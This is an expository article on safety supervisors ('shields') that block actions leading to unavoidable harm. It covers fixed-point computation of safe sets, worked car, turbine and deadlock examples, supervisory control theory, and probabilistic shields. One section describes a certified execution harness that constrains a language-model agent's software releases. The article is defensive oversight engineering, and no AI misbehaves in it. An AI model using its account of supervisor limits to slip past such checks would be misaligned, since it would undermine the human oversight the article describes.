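# Foreseeable hazards: how a safety supervisor decides that an action leaves no way to avoid harm

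## What a safety supervisor does and what it has to work with

A safety supervisor is a person or program that checks each action an agent proposes and can block or replace it before the agent carries it out. Engineers attach supervisors to robots, industrial plants and software that learns by trial and error, so that safety does not depend on the agent's judgement. The job is fairly easy when an action causes harm directly, but much harder when the action is harmless in itself and leads to a state where harm can no longer be prevented. Either kind of action is a foreseeable hazard if the supervisor could identify it in advance from the information and model it has.

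A car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, on a street too narrow for swerving. The car hasn't touched anyone yet, but if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 12 metres to stop and will hit the pedestrian whatever the driver does now. The driver's mistake was not braking earlier, when there were still 12 metres left. If a supervisor checks ten times a second whether the next move would cause contact, it steps in when about 1.4 metres remain, and the car hits the pedestrian at 47 km/h.

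How much earlier the supervisor must act depends on momentum. In *The region of inevitable collision*, Steven LaValle works out the simplest case, a point mass that can brake with at most one unit of force. From speed $v$ it needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. The car above would need 48 metres at 100 km/h but only about 12 centimetres at walking pace, where checking for contact would be almost enough. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same contrast between a slow car, which can brake at the last second, and a fast one, where a human supervisor has to recognise the danger some time before the accident. In their main example, a figure moves around a grid with lava pits, and a human blocks it only when it tries to step into a pit. This works because the figure has no momentum,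 so at the edge of the lava it can always go somewhere else.

### The supervisor's loop

In each round, the agent observes the situation and proposes an action. The supervisor uses the proposal and its own view of the situation to decide whether the action is hazardous, then allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. The environment changes in response, and the next round begins. Abel and colleagues model the human supervisor as a function that takes the history so far and a proposed action, and returns either that action or a different one. The human doesn't need access to the agent's inner workings, so the same supervisor can oversee very different agents.

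If the agent is still learning, somebody also has to decide what it gets to observe after an intervention. In the lava grid the blocked agent finds itself in the same cell as before, with a reward of −200 or worse. It receives no sign that a human stepped in. The bookkeeping is different when the supervisor substitutes an action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, recommends crediting the reward to the action that the supervisor chose. Otherwise the agent may learn that its own dangerous proposal was what paid off. ("Shield" is the usual name for a supervisor in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards.)

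The supervisor can either give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, which the survey calls pre-shielding, or wait for the agent's choice and veto it if necessary, which it calls post-shielding. Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the agent and is simple to install if the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Post-shielding works with almost any agent, but overriding the agent's choices can slow its exploration. The supervisor can reduce this effect by substituting an action close to the one proposed, or the agent's next choice if the agent provides a ranking.

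A filter also has more work to do than a veto, because it has to judge every action available in the current state. That is easy for a machine with three settings, but a language-model agent that can type any command into a computer has no comparable list of options, so a veto is the practical choice.

Blocking and replacing are also different powers. The word "supervisor" comes from control engineering, where Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham used it in the early 1980s for a device that can only disable events. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, explain that the word was meant to distinguish it from a "controller", which conventionally forces things to happen. Such a supervisor can forbid a machine to start, but it cannot prevent a breakdown or a lost data packet. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, describe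 a supervisor that can also force certain events, which can pre-empt events that it could not have disabled. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) covers a supervisor that observes only some of what happens.

### States, actions and a model of what follows

To judge a proposal, the supervisor needs a description of the present and some means of working out what could come next.

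A state is everything about the situation that matters for what can happen next, and the state space is the set of all states the system could be in. Position alone is rarely enough to describe a state. *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (2022) describes a supervisor for a car that learns to drive on a track. The supervisor has a precomputed list of states from which a safe action always remains, and the shape of this safe region depends on which way the car is facing. A car near the edge of the track may be safe if it points along the track but have no safe action left if it points at the boundary. For a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, the shield survey leaves the temperature and the drone's destination out of the state, because neither affects whether the drone can avoid a collision.

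An action is something the agent can do in one step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "brake whenever something is less than 15 metres ahead". A supervisor needs the concept of a policy because "there is no way out" means that no possible policy avoids harm, including those the agent would never follow.

A transition model describes which states can follow from a given state and action. In the survey's drone example, the wind blows from the southwest. If the drone flies north from a certain cell of the map, it reaches the cell to the north with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind carries it northeast into a building. If there isn't enough data to estimate $p$, the model can list both outcomes without probabilities, and a cautious supervisor then plans for the worse one. With either kind of model, the supervisor will let the agent enter a dangerous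 state if the model wrongly shows that state as harmless.

Finally there are the damage states, which the designers have declared to be harm in themselves.

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy gas turbine in which all of this fits into a few lines. The state consists of the fuel level $f$, between 0 and 1, and the strength $h$ of a humming in the combustion chamber that can wreck the turbine. The agent has three actions: lower the fuel by 0.05, keep it, or raise it by 0.05. The transition model multiplies the humming at each step by twice the new fuel level (and never lets it fall below a fifth of that level). Humming therefore builds up above half fuel and dies away below it. The reward rises with fuel and falls with humming,

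$$r = 4f^2 - \left(\frac{h - f/5}{5}\right)^2,$$

and any state with a reward below −1 counts as damage.

Now start the turbine at fuel 0.90 and humming 3, and let the agent do the most cautious thing available, which is to cut the fuel at every step. The equations give:

| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 5.10 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 8.16 | 0.00 |
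| 3 | 0.75 | 12.24 | −3.60 |

The starting state has a reward far above the threshold, yet three steps later the turbine is damaged. No other sequence of actions would prevent this, because cutting the fuel at every step already keeps the humming as low as the model allows. At fuel 0.90, humming counts as damage only above about 10.5, but the same equations show that damage is already unavoidable once humming exceeds about 0.73. Hans and colleagues say the particular difficulty of their test problem is that many states that seem safe by their current reward lead inevitably to damage.

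### Three questions that people run together

Discussions of safety supervisors tend to mix up three questions whose answers come from different sources: what counts as damage, which actions make damage unavoidable, and what the agent should do instead of a blocked action.

The people who design or commission the system decide what counts as damage. Raising the turbine's threshold from −1 to 0, for example, would make more states count as damage without changing the turbine. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, state that their theory assumes a description of the desired behaviour is available and does not address how to obtain it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argue that hard-coded avoidance works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, as with a robot helicopter that must not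 hit the ground. They doubt that it can work for an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, where the possible failures are too many to list. Perfect foresight would not help with a harm that the designers forgot, because the supervisor would not treat it as damage.

Once the list of damage states and the transition model are fixed, by contrast, which actions lead unavoidably to damage is a question of fact, even if nobody can compute the answer. The theory of foreseeable hazards addresses this question, which also arises in systems where nothing physically moves. Dijkstra (1968), in *Co-operating sequential processes*, considers a computer with 100 pages of memory and two programs. One program holds 40 pages and may eventually need 80; the other holds 20 and may need 60. That leaves 40 pages free. Either program may return pages along the way, but it might also claim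 its full maximum before returning any. Each now requests one more page. If the computer grants both requests, 38 pages are free while each program may still need 39, and the two could wait for each other forever. Dijkstra called this the "deadly embrace"; the modern term is deadlock.

His remedy, the banker's algorithm, is effectively a safety supervisor. Before granting a page, it checks whether every program could still finish afterward, one after another, even if each demanded its full maximum. In the example it grants the first request, because the 39 pages left free still cover one program's remaining need of 39. The second program has to wait, because granting its request would remove that guarantee. Granting it would have caused no immediate problem and might never have caused one. NYU's *Operating Systems* (2008), a set of lecture notes, points out that from many such unsafe states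 all the programs will finish if the manager is lucky.

What a supervisor can do instead of a blocked action depends on the situation. Dijkstra's programs can wait, because a paused program does no harm, but a car cannot pause at 50 km/h. Amodei and colleagues note that suddenly stopping is far from passive for an agent carrying a heavy box. They also list finding safe things for an agent to do while it waits for a human's verdict as an open problem. One common answer is to substitute the closest action that still leaves a way to avoid harm, as in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Another is a fixed manoeuvre such as braking or landing. In *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, Gleirscher and Peleska (2021) describe a supervisor for a welding robot that shares a work cell with a human operator. It must detect a critical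 event and bring the cell into a safe state, and it must also restart the work afterwards.

The welding cell also shows that the questions are easy to confuse. Its designers listed an operator standing near the active welder as a critical event, although this is not itself an injury, because they had already worked out in their heads that an injury could follow. With three such risk factors, each of which can be inactive, active or mitigated, there are at most 27 combinations, so making the list by hand is reasonable. When the state space is large and the route from a harmless-looking action to the damage is long, the supervisor has to derive the hazards from the model instead.

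### Where the idea comes from

The idea has appeared in several fields. In the 1960s, Dijkstra used it in a rule for allocating memory in operating systems. In the 1980s, Ramadge and Wonham developed it into a general theory, based on finite automata, of supervisors for discrete-event systems, such as factories and communication networks, whose state changes in abrupt jumps. In the early 2000s, Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama applied it to robot motion planning in *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?*, which defines a state in which the robot eventually hits an obstacle no matter what path it follows. In reinforcement learning, Hans and colleagues drew the distinction in 2008, and later work such as *Safe Value Functions* (2021) and *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) takes its vocabulary from viability theory, the mathematics of staying within constraints indefinitely.

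The names do not line up well:

| Source | Damage state | Irrecoverable state (no damage yet, but no policy can avoid it) |
|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | deadly embrace | unsafe situation (avoidable only with luck) |
| LaValle | obstacle region | rest of the region of inevitable collision |
| Hans and colleagues | fatal transition | supercritical state |
| *Safe Value Functions* | failure set | other states outside the viability kernel |
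| *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | unsafe state | dangerous state |

In Dijkstra's lectures, "unsafe" describes a situation in which nothing has gone wrong yet, but in the literature on shields it means the harm itself.

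## The criterion: damage now, or no way left to avoid it

An action is hazardous if it causes damage or leads to a state in which every available action is hazardous. Because this definition is recursive, it can cover actions taken many steps before the damage. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle imagines a small plane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors, where it will eventually crash. A crash is unavoidable from every state inside the cave, and from every state outside it in which the plane can no longer avoid flying in.

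### Why the definition needs a fixed point

A supervisor that uses the definition as a procedure checks an action by working out the next state, checking every action available there, and so on. The procedure ends if every branch soon ends in a crash. For a parked car, however, the check is circular, because staying parked is hazardous if every action available to a parked car is hazardous, and one of those actions is staying parked.

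The definition is still ambiguous when read as an equation, because the equation has more than one solution. One solution labels every action in every state hazardous. Each action then leads to a state in which every action is hazardous, so the labels satisfy the definition. Under this solution, the parked car has no way to avoid harm, although nothing threatens it.

The solution to pick is the one with the fewest hazards, in which nothing counts as hazardous unless a chain of forced steps connects it to actual damage. Write $D$ for the set of damage states and $f(s,a)$ for the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Start with $H_0 = D$ and compute

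$$H_{k+1} = H_k \cup \{\, s : f(s,a) \in H_k \text{ for every available action } a \,\}.$$

In words: start from the damage states, add every state whose actions all lead into the set, and repeat until a round adds nothing. Another round would then leave the set unchanged, which is what mathematicians mean by a fixed point. The states that the rounds added are the irrecoverable ones, and everything outside the final set is the safe set. With finitely many states the procedure has to stop, because every round except the last adds at least one. (If an action has several possible outcomes, a single bad one is enough to make it hazardous. Which outcomes count is a question for the next section.)

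The calculation can also start with everything that isn't immediate damage and remove whatever makes damage unavoidable. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, did this for two simple models of a hopping leg. The state was the height of the hop, the action was the angle at which the leg lands, and failure meant hitting the ground or reversing direction. They laid an 800 by 800 grid over the combinations of state and action, removed those that fail at once, then repeatedly removed those that lead to a state with no remaining actions. The later rounds removed almost nothing except in unusual corner cases, so for these models, checking for immediate failure is nearly the whole criterion.

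*Dynamical Packaging Systems* (2026) proves that the trimmed set is the largest solution of the equation for safe states. It also shows that in a finite system, a state is safe exactly when the system can get from it to a cycle of harmless states without damage on the way. The system can then stay safe forever by repeating the cycle, which for the parked car is a single state.

### A car and a wall

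A car is $d$ cells from a wall, with $d$ between 0 and 9, and travels at a speed $v$ between 0 and 4. At each step the driver changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, within those limits, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. It crashes if $d$ falls below 0. There are 50 states, and the only damage is the crash.

In round 1 the procedure adds the six states in which even braking causes a crash on the next move. At speed 4 the driver can at best slow to 3 and move three cells, and so crashes from distances 0, 1 and 2. At speed 3 the driver crashes from distances 0 and 1, and at speed 2 only from distance 0.

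Round 2 adds states from which the driver can survive the next move only by landing in one of those six. From distance 2 at speed 3, for instance, braking brings the car to distance 0 at speed 2, while holding speed or accelerating crashes it immediately. Distances 3 and 4 at speed 4 also join in this round. Round 3 adds one state, distance 5 at speed 4, and round 4 adds none. The numbers below give the round in which each state joined the set, and a dot marks a safe state.

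| Speed | d=0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | · | · | · | · |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 2 | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 0 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |

So 10 of the 50 states are irrecoverable. We can check the count with a formula: under full braking the car still covers $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 0 = v(v-1)/2$ cells, so a state is irrecoverable if $d$ is less than that. This is the grid version of LaValle's stopping distance of $v^2/2$. The procedure found these states without the formula, by trying every action in every state, so it would work just as well in a system where nobody knows the best emergency manoeuvre.

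Now suppose the car is at distance 5 and speed 2, and the agent proposes accelerating. The car would move three cells, to distance 2 at speed 3, without hitting the wall. Even if the driver then braked as hard as possible, the car would move two cells, to distance 0 at speed 2. It would have to move one more cell on the third step, even under braking, and would hit the wall. If the agent held its speed instead, the car would reach distance 3 at speed 2, with room to stop. The supervisor therefore blocks the acceleration and allows the agent to hold speed or brake.

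The supervisor for this car has a single rule, which is to allow the next speed $w$ only if $d$ is at least $w(w+1)/2$. The speed limit is therefore 1 at one or two cells from the wall, 2 at three to five cells, and 3 at six to nine cells. Speed 4 would require ten cells, so the supervisor never allows it. The 40 safe states have 106 actions in total. Of these, 26 are hazardous, but only 8 crash the car immediately. A supervisor that checked only for immediate crashes would allow the other 18.

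### One step of checking replaces unlimited lookahead

If the safe set from the procedure is stored as a table, a supervisor that only checks whether the next state is in the table makes the same decisions as one that could search every possible future.

If the next state is in the table, at least one of its actions leads to another state in the table, since otherwise the procedure would have marked it as lost. The same is true of each state after that, so some policy can stay in the table forever. Since the table contains no damage states, that policy avoids damage.

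If the next state is missing from the table, it is either damage or a state that the procedure added in some round $k$. Every action in a round-$k$ state leads to damage or to a state from an earlier round. The round number therefore falls at every step until damage occurs, which takes at most $k$ steps whatever the agent does, so even an unlimited search would find no way to avoid it.

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) rely on the same property in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, but they score states instead of listing them. With a suitable score, a one-step check is enough to guarantee safety indefinitely. They call a state $k$-irrecoverable if it leads to damage within $k$ steps regardless of control, and they have to assume that some fixed number bounds $k$ for all irrecoverable states. A finite model like the car's doesn't require this assumption, because the bound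 is the number of rounds that added states, here three.

The countdown also explains why stopping the procedure early is unsafe. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) describes the intermediate results as the states from which a manager can keep the system acceptable until time $k$. These sets shrink as $k$ grows and are too large until they stop changing, at which point they equal the true safe set. If the car's procedure stops after round 2, distance 5 at speed 4 still looks safe. An unfinished table thus misses hazards and never raises false alarms, whereas a safety device should err toward false alarms.

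The lookahead still requires computation, which has to be finished before the agent starts. Whether this is feasible depends on the size of the state space.

### Why no safe supervisor can allow more

The supervisor that blocks exactly the hazardous actions is also maximally permissive, meaning that any other supervisor that guarantees safety allows only a subset of the actions it allows. If the system starts in the safe set, this supervisor keeps it there, and the agent always has a permitted action because every safe state has an action that leads to another safe state. A supervisor that allows, in some safe state, an action this one blocks cannot guarantee safety, because that action leads to a state from which damage follows within $k$ steps, however strict the supervisor becomes afterwards.

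Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, state this as a theorem about games on graphs and credit it to Bernet and colleagues. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds that the maximally permissive supervisor is unique and needs no memory, so it can decide from the current state alone. If the car is at distance 5 and speed 2, how it reached that state makes no difference.

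The supervisor in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) has only a coarse model of the environment, so it may block an action that would have been harmless in the real one. The paper shows that whenever the supervisor blocks an action, there is some environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. The supervisor therefore blocks as little as possible given that model and those observations, though a better model might let it block less.

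The theorem applies to goals of avoiding something, but not to goals of achieving something. Suppose the car must also eventually drive up to the wall and park there. Waiting one more step never makes that impossible, so a supervisor never has to forbid waiting, yet an agent that always waits never arrives. For goals of this kind, Anand and colleagues add a different kind of rule, such as "if the system keeps returning to this state, it must keep taking one of these exits". *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses the partial remedy of blocking actions that make the goal unreachable, such as draining a drone's battery before it reaches its destination. This keeps the destination reachable, but whether the drone gets there still depends on the agent.

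### The same set under different names

Researchers in at least four fields arrived at this set of states from which harm can no longer be avoided, some by describing it directly and others by describing the states outside it.

Robotics researchers have mostly worked with the lost states. Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* allows for moving obstacles. They wanted a robot to be able to plan through partly unknown surroundings while always being able to avoid unexpected obstacles. LaValle's region of inevitable collision is the same idea, but it also includes the obstacles themselves. His definition counts only plans that continue forever, so a planner can't treat a state as safe by ending its plan just before the wall. A car without reverse gear in a dead-end alley will never get out, but it isn't in the region because it can stop.

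The viability kernel is the safe set. The term comes from viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin and others developed from 1976 on with living systems and economies in mind as much as machines. *Safe Value Functions* calls the complement of this set the unviability kernel. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* adapts an algorithm for computing the kernel to the problem of inevitable collision states.

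Computer scientists came to the set through game theory. In Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, the system plays against an environment that chooses its moves freely, and the system loses if it ever reaches a forbidden state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. When the environment has no choices, as with the car and the wall, the winning region is the viability kernel.

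Control engineers also use other names for the kernel. *Safety with Agency* (2025), on a safety filter for racing drivers, uses the term "maximal safe set". *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) equates the kernel with the largest safe controlled invariant set and with the complement of the backward reachable set.

That last term is easy to misread, because other authors use it for a set calculated backwards from a goal instead of from the damage. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a walking robot whose path to its target is blocked. The robot is outside the set of states from which it can reach the target, but it is still inside the viability kernel because it can stand where it is without falling over.

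### What the criterion takes for granted

The procedure starts from a set of damage states, so the damage must be describable as states. This can include breaking a rule about a sequence of events, if the state records the relevant history. Alshiekh and colleagues' running example is a 100-litre hot water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, with a valve that must keep each setting for at least three seconds to reduce wear. The valve rule becomes a condition on states once the state includes how long ago the valve last moved. The combined model has 602 states. The resulting supervisor blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, a limit that was not in the specification, because three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second could then fill the tank.

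If the designers leave a damage state off the list, the supervisor misses both that state and every state from which the system can no longer avoid it.

A list that is too long can be just as useless. Suppose the designers of the car decide that standing still also counts as damage, because it blocks the road. Each requirement is reasonable on its own, but the car must eventually either stop or hit the wall, so the procedure marks all 50 states as lost. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends lowering the requirements in such a case, if possible, but the supervisor can't decide which one to drop.

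The criterion also assumes that the supervisor knows the current state. Take the car at distance 5 and speed 2 again, with a sensor that reads 6. Accelerating is allowed from distance 6, so the supervisor permits it, and the car can no longer avoid harm. Allowing only actions that are safe in every state compatible with the reading solves this for the car, where braking is never worse than the alternatives, but it doesn't work in general. Suppose a robot may be in either of two safe states. If only turning left is safe in one and only turning right is safe in the other, no action is safe in both. The supervisor would then need a safe set of *states of knowledge*, and the shield survey warns that computing policies for partly observed systems is hard or even undecidable. The survey also reports that cautious approximations work for some non-trivial examples.

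*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) takes a similar approach to uncertainty about the transition model. Its learned model predicts a region that should contain the next state, rather than a single point, and an action passes the safety check only if every state in that region does.

In physical systems, distance and speed are continuous. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) points out that the exact procedure would have to manipulate arbitrary sets, which no computer can do, so the paper runs the procedure on a grid. Under certain technical assumptions, the result lies inside the true safe set and approaches it as the grid gets finer. But *A Quantitative Approach* notes that for systems that move in discrete steps, a grid calculation of this kind may label unsafe states as safe. The proof of the one-step check covers the grid, and it applies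 to the car on the road only if the approximation never labels an unsafe state as safe.

### Is "for ever" the right demand?

Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, argues that a robot should reason over an infinite time horizon. In his example, a robot moves along a line with an object coming towards it. Because the object would still hit the robot if it stopped, the robot has to brake, reverse and match the object's speed $v_b$. This takes a distance of $(v+v_b)^2/2a$, where $v$ is the robot's initial speed and $a$ is its maximum acceleration. When both move at the same speed, that is four times the ordinary stopping distance. A robot that looks only a few seconds ahead may find that it can avoid a collision for that long and wrongly treat its situation as safe. A longer finite horizon doesn't solve this in general, because the collision can lie arbitrarily far in the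 future.

Fraichard then compares the criterion with robots that were in use, including museum guides such as Rhino and Minerva and an automated wheelchair tested in the concourse of Ulm's main station. All of them ignored the movement of the people around them or looked only a limited time ahead, but none had noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectures that the people avoided the robots. That is plausible, but the record also fits the view that slow robots among attentive people don't need safety guarantees that extend indefinitely.

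Fraichard allows a finite horizon in two cases. Among fixed obstacles, the robot need only look ahead as far as its stopping time, and on its way to a safe goal, it need only look ahead to its arrival. Both cases fit the description of the safe set in terms of loops, because a system that can reach something safe it can keep doing can stay safe for ever. Demanding safety for ever becomes unreasonable where no such loop exists. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* concedes that such safety is impossible to ensure in general among moving obstacles, and achieves it in two special cases. Chance events make the demand even harder to meet, since a failure that can happen at every step eventually will.

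### Driving up to the edge

The criterion divides states into safe and lost, but doesn't measure how close a safe state is to being lost. Suppose the car is at distance 6 and speed 2, and the agent accelerates, which the supervisor allows. The car is now at distance 3 and speed 3, and the only permitted action is to brake. It brakes to distance 1 at speed 2, where again it can only brake, then to distance 0 at speed 1, and comes to rest against the wall. All of these states are in the safe set. But if the brakes respond one step late at distance 3, the car moves three cells instead of two and can no longer avoid the crash.

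A maximally permissive supervisor blocks nothing it could allow, so it has no margin for error in its model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore lists enough lead time for sensing and switching delays among the conditions for a safe takeover. Intervening at the last moment also makes driving rougher. In a simulation in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023), a filter that acted only at the boundary prevented collisions, but its commands jittered and jumped to the control limits.

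Heim and colleagues propose measuring how close a state is to being irrecoverable by the number of safe actions that remain. Their toy example is a hovering spaceship with five states, in which gravity pulls harder near the ground. State 5 is the crash and state 4 is irrecoverable. State 3 is safe, but only one action there avoids a crash, and the ship can never climb back to the states above. The criterion treats state 3 the same as the highest state, even though state 3 leaves less room for error.

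*Viability of Future Actions* turns this count into a training method. The agent gets a bonus for keeping its choice of actions random. A safe policy can be random only among safe actions, so the bonus draws the agent away from states where few safe actions are left. On a grid with a cliff, a larger bonus moved the learned path further from the edge and made it more robust to random errors in the agent's actions, but it also made the path to the target longer.

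## Unavoidable by whom, and against which events

In the previous section, only the driver's actions affected the car, but most systems share their surroundings with people, other machines and the weather. For these systems, "harm cannot be avoided" has no definite meaning until designers specify whose actions count as means of avoiding the harm and which behaviour of the surroundings the system has to withstand. Designers who choose differently get different supervisors from the same list of damage states.

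Suppose the wall is a closed gate with an attendant. At each step, just before the car moves, the attendant may open the gate, which then stays open. The car is again at distance 5 and speed 2, and the agent again proposes accelerating. If the car accelerates, it can't stop in time, but it crashes only if the attendant does nothing for three steps in a row. Whether the acceleration is hazardous depends on what the designers assume about the attendant.

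### One gate, three answers

Write $e$ for what the surroundings do in one step, so that the next state is $f(s,a,e)$. In the cooperative version of the criterion, a state is irrecoverable only if damage follows even when the surroundings do whatever helps most:

$$H_{k+1} = H_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } a \text{ and every } e,\ f(s,a,e) \in H_k \,\}.$$

In the worst-case version, one unhelpful response to each action is enough:

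$$H_{k+1} = H_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } a \text{ there is some } e \text{ with } f(s,a,e) \in H_k \,\}.$$

The probabilistic version needs a probability for each response and calculates a risk instead of a set:

$$r_{k+1}(s) = \min_a \sum_e P(e \mid s,a)\; r_k\big(f(s,a,e)\big).$$

The risk $r_k(s)$ is the lowest probability of damage within $k$ steps that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It is always 1 in damage states, and $r_0$ is 0 everywhere else. The designers choose a tolerance, and a state counts as irrecoverable if its risk exceeds that tolerance.

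Suppose the attendant has a 90% chance of opening the gate at each step. Ten of the car's 50 states were irrecoverable when the gate was a wall. A state that joined the irrecoverable set in round $k$ leaves the car at most $k$ moves before impact, so the attendant gets $k$ chances to open the gate and fails every time with probability $0.1^k$. The risk of impact is therefore 10% in the six states from round 1, 1% in the three from round 2, and 0.1% in the one from round 3.

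| Version | Irrecoverable states while the gate is closed | Accelerating from distance 5 at speed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0 | allowed |
| Probabilistic, tolerance 5% | 6 | allowed (risk 0.1%) |
| Worst case | 10 | blocked |

The cooperative answer makes sense if the attendant works with the car and can see it coming. The worst-case answer is prudent if the attendant is a stranger who may be asleep. The probabilistic answer depends on the 90% figure, which somebody has to measure. In a finite model where every listed response has some chance of happening, a state is safe under the worst-case rule exactly when its risk is zero, so tolerating any risk above zero can only loosen that rule.

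In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues explicitly model how people in a pedestrian zone react to a robot. "Passive" people ignore the robot, while "active" people change their speed or direction to reduce the risk, with an effort between 0 (no reaction) and 1 (as hard as they can). Active people never increase the risk, so a calculation that treats everyone as passive gives a risk at least as high as the true one. The model leaves out hostile people, who would need an effort below zero.

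### Events that the supervisor cannot refuse

Ramadge and Wonham's supervisory control theory uses the worst-case version. It divides events into controllable ones, which the supervisor may disable, and uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown, which it cannot disable.

This division simplifies the criterion because the supervisor can always refuse every controllable event and wait. A state is therefore irrecoverable exactly when some chain of uncontrollable events leads from it to damage. The trimming procedure from the previous section only has to remove states from which a single uncontrollable event leads outside the remaining set. A model of a moving car would have to include "the car rolls on" as an uncontrollable event.

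A supervisor that refuses everything is safe but useless, so the theory usually also requires that the system can always finish its task. A supervisor that meets this requirement is called nonblocking. The calculation then also removes states from which the task can no longer be finished. After that, uncontrollable events may lead from some of the remaining states to removed ones, so the two kinds of removal alternate until there are no more states to remove.

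### The rollout that completes by itself

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies this calculation to a language-model agent that releases software. The agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, and asks a human for approval. It then starts a rollout, which puts the new version into production. At any time an incident can freeze all releases until somebody lifts the freeze. The only damage in the paper's model is a release that goes live during a freeze.

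The model has a built-in rule that a rollout can start only while no freeze is in force. But once a rollout has started, the deployment machinery completes it automatically. If an incident triggers a freeze before then, the new version goes live during the freeze. The agent has a command to discard such a rollout, but the rollout may complete before the agent issues the command.

The incident and the completion are both uncontrollable, so a state with a rollout under way is irrecoverable even when there is no incident. The supervisor must therefore prevent rollouts from starting. No other route leads to production, so no safe supervisor can allow any deployment.

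Of the model's 30 reachable states, the calculation removes two that are damage and two in which a rollout is under way, one with a freeze and one without. It removes another two because the agent must always be able to finish, and in these states it holds an approval that it can never use. Four more states are harmless, but the system can reach them only by starting a rollout, so the supervised system never reaches them. It reaches the remaining 20, and the agent has not deployed anything in any of them.

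This result is still optimistic, because it assumes the supervisor can prevent the useless approvals by disabling a human's decision to approve. If the human's decision and the test verdict also count as uncontrollable, only the six states in which the task is already over remain, and no supervisor can be both safe and nonblocking.

Gu and Zhu fix this by splitting the rollout into two steps. The machinery prepares the new version and then stops, and a separate publish command makes it live. The supervisor can refuse this command during a freeze, and the prepared release waits until the freeze ends. The supervisor keeps 30 of the new model's 32 reachable states, excluding only the two damage states, and the agent can now deploy.

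How the designers classify the completion matters as much as the mechanism itself. Gu and Zhu also ran the calculation on the original 30 states with the completion marked as controllable, as if the supervisor could hold back a rollout that is about to finish. That version keeps 28 states and permits deployment. Both calculations are for the same software and differ only in this classification. A designer who wrongly marks the completion as controllable gets a proof of safety for a system that can publish during a freeze.

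The repaired design requires that the supervisor already have information about any freeze when the agent asks to publish, so Gu and Zhu suggest that it query the source of freezes before it admits a release.

An incident would rarely occur during a rollout. For another calculation, Gu and Zhu assume that a rollout under way completes at fifty times the rate at which incidents occur, so about 2% of rollouts would have an incident before they finished. The worst-case supervisor forbids all rollouts because of those 2%, while a more tolerant supervisor might allow them.

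### Tolerating some risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues designed a tolerant supervisor in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). For each action, it looks up the probability of damage if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It blocks the action if this probability is too far above that of the safest available action.

Their threshold is relative. With a strictness $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the supervisor allows action $a$ if

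$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(a) \le \text{risk}(\text{safest action}).$$

At $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions pass, and at $\delta = 0$ every action passes. At $\delta = 0.5$ the agent may take up to twice the lowest possible risk. If the safest action carries a 1% risk, the limit is 2%, but if it carries a 40% risk, the limit is 80%, so the rule is most lenient in the worst situations. If some action carries no risk, the rule blocks every action that carries any, unless $\delta$ is zero.

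An absolute threshold avoids this by fixing one limit for all states, but it can leave the agent with no allowed action. *Towards Responsible AI* compares absolute and relative thresholds of 0.6 on the probability of staying safe. If the safest action in a state has probability 0.75, the absolute rule allows actions down to 0.6, and the relative rule allows them down to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. If the safest action only reached 0.5, the absolute rule would block every action. The usual solution is to take the safest action anyway. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the action closest to the threshold and any others whose probabilities lie within a set margin of it.

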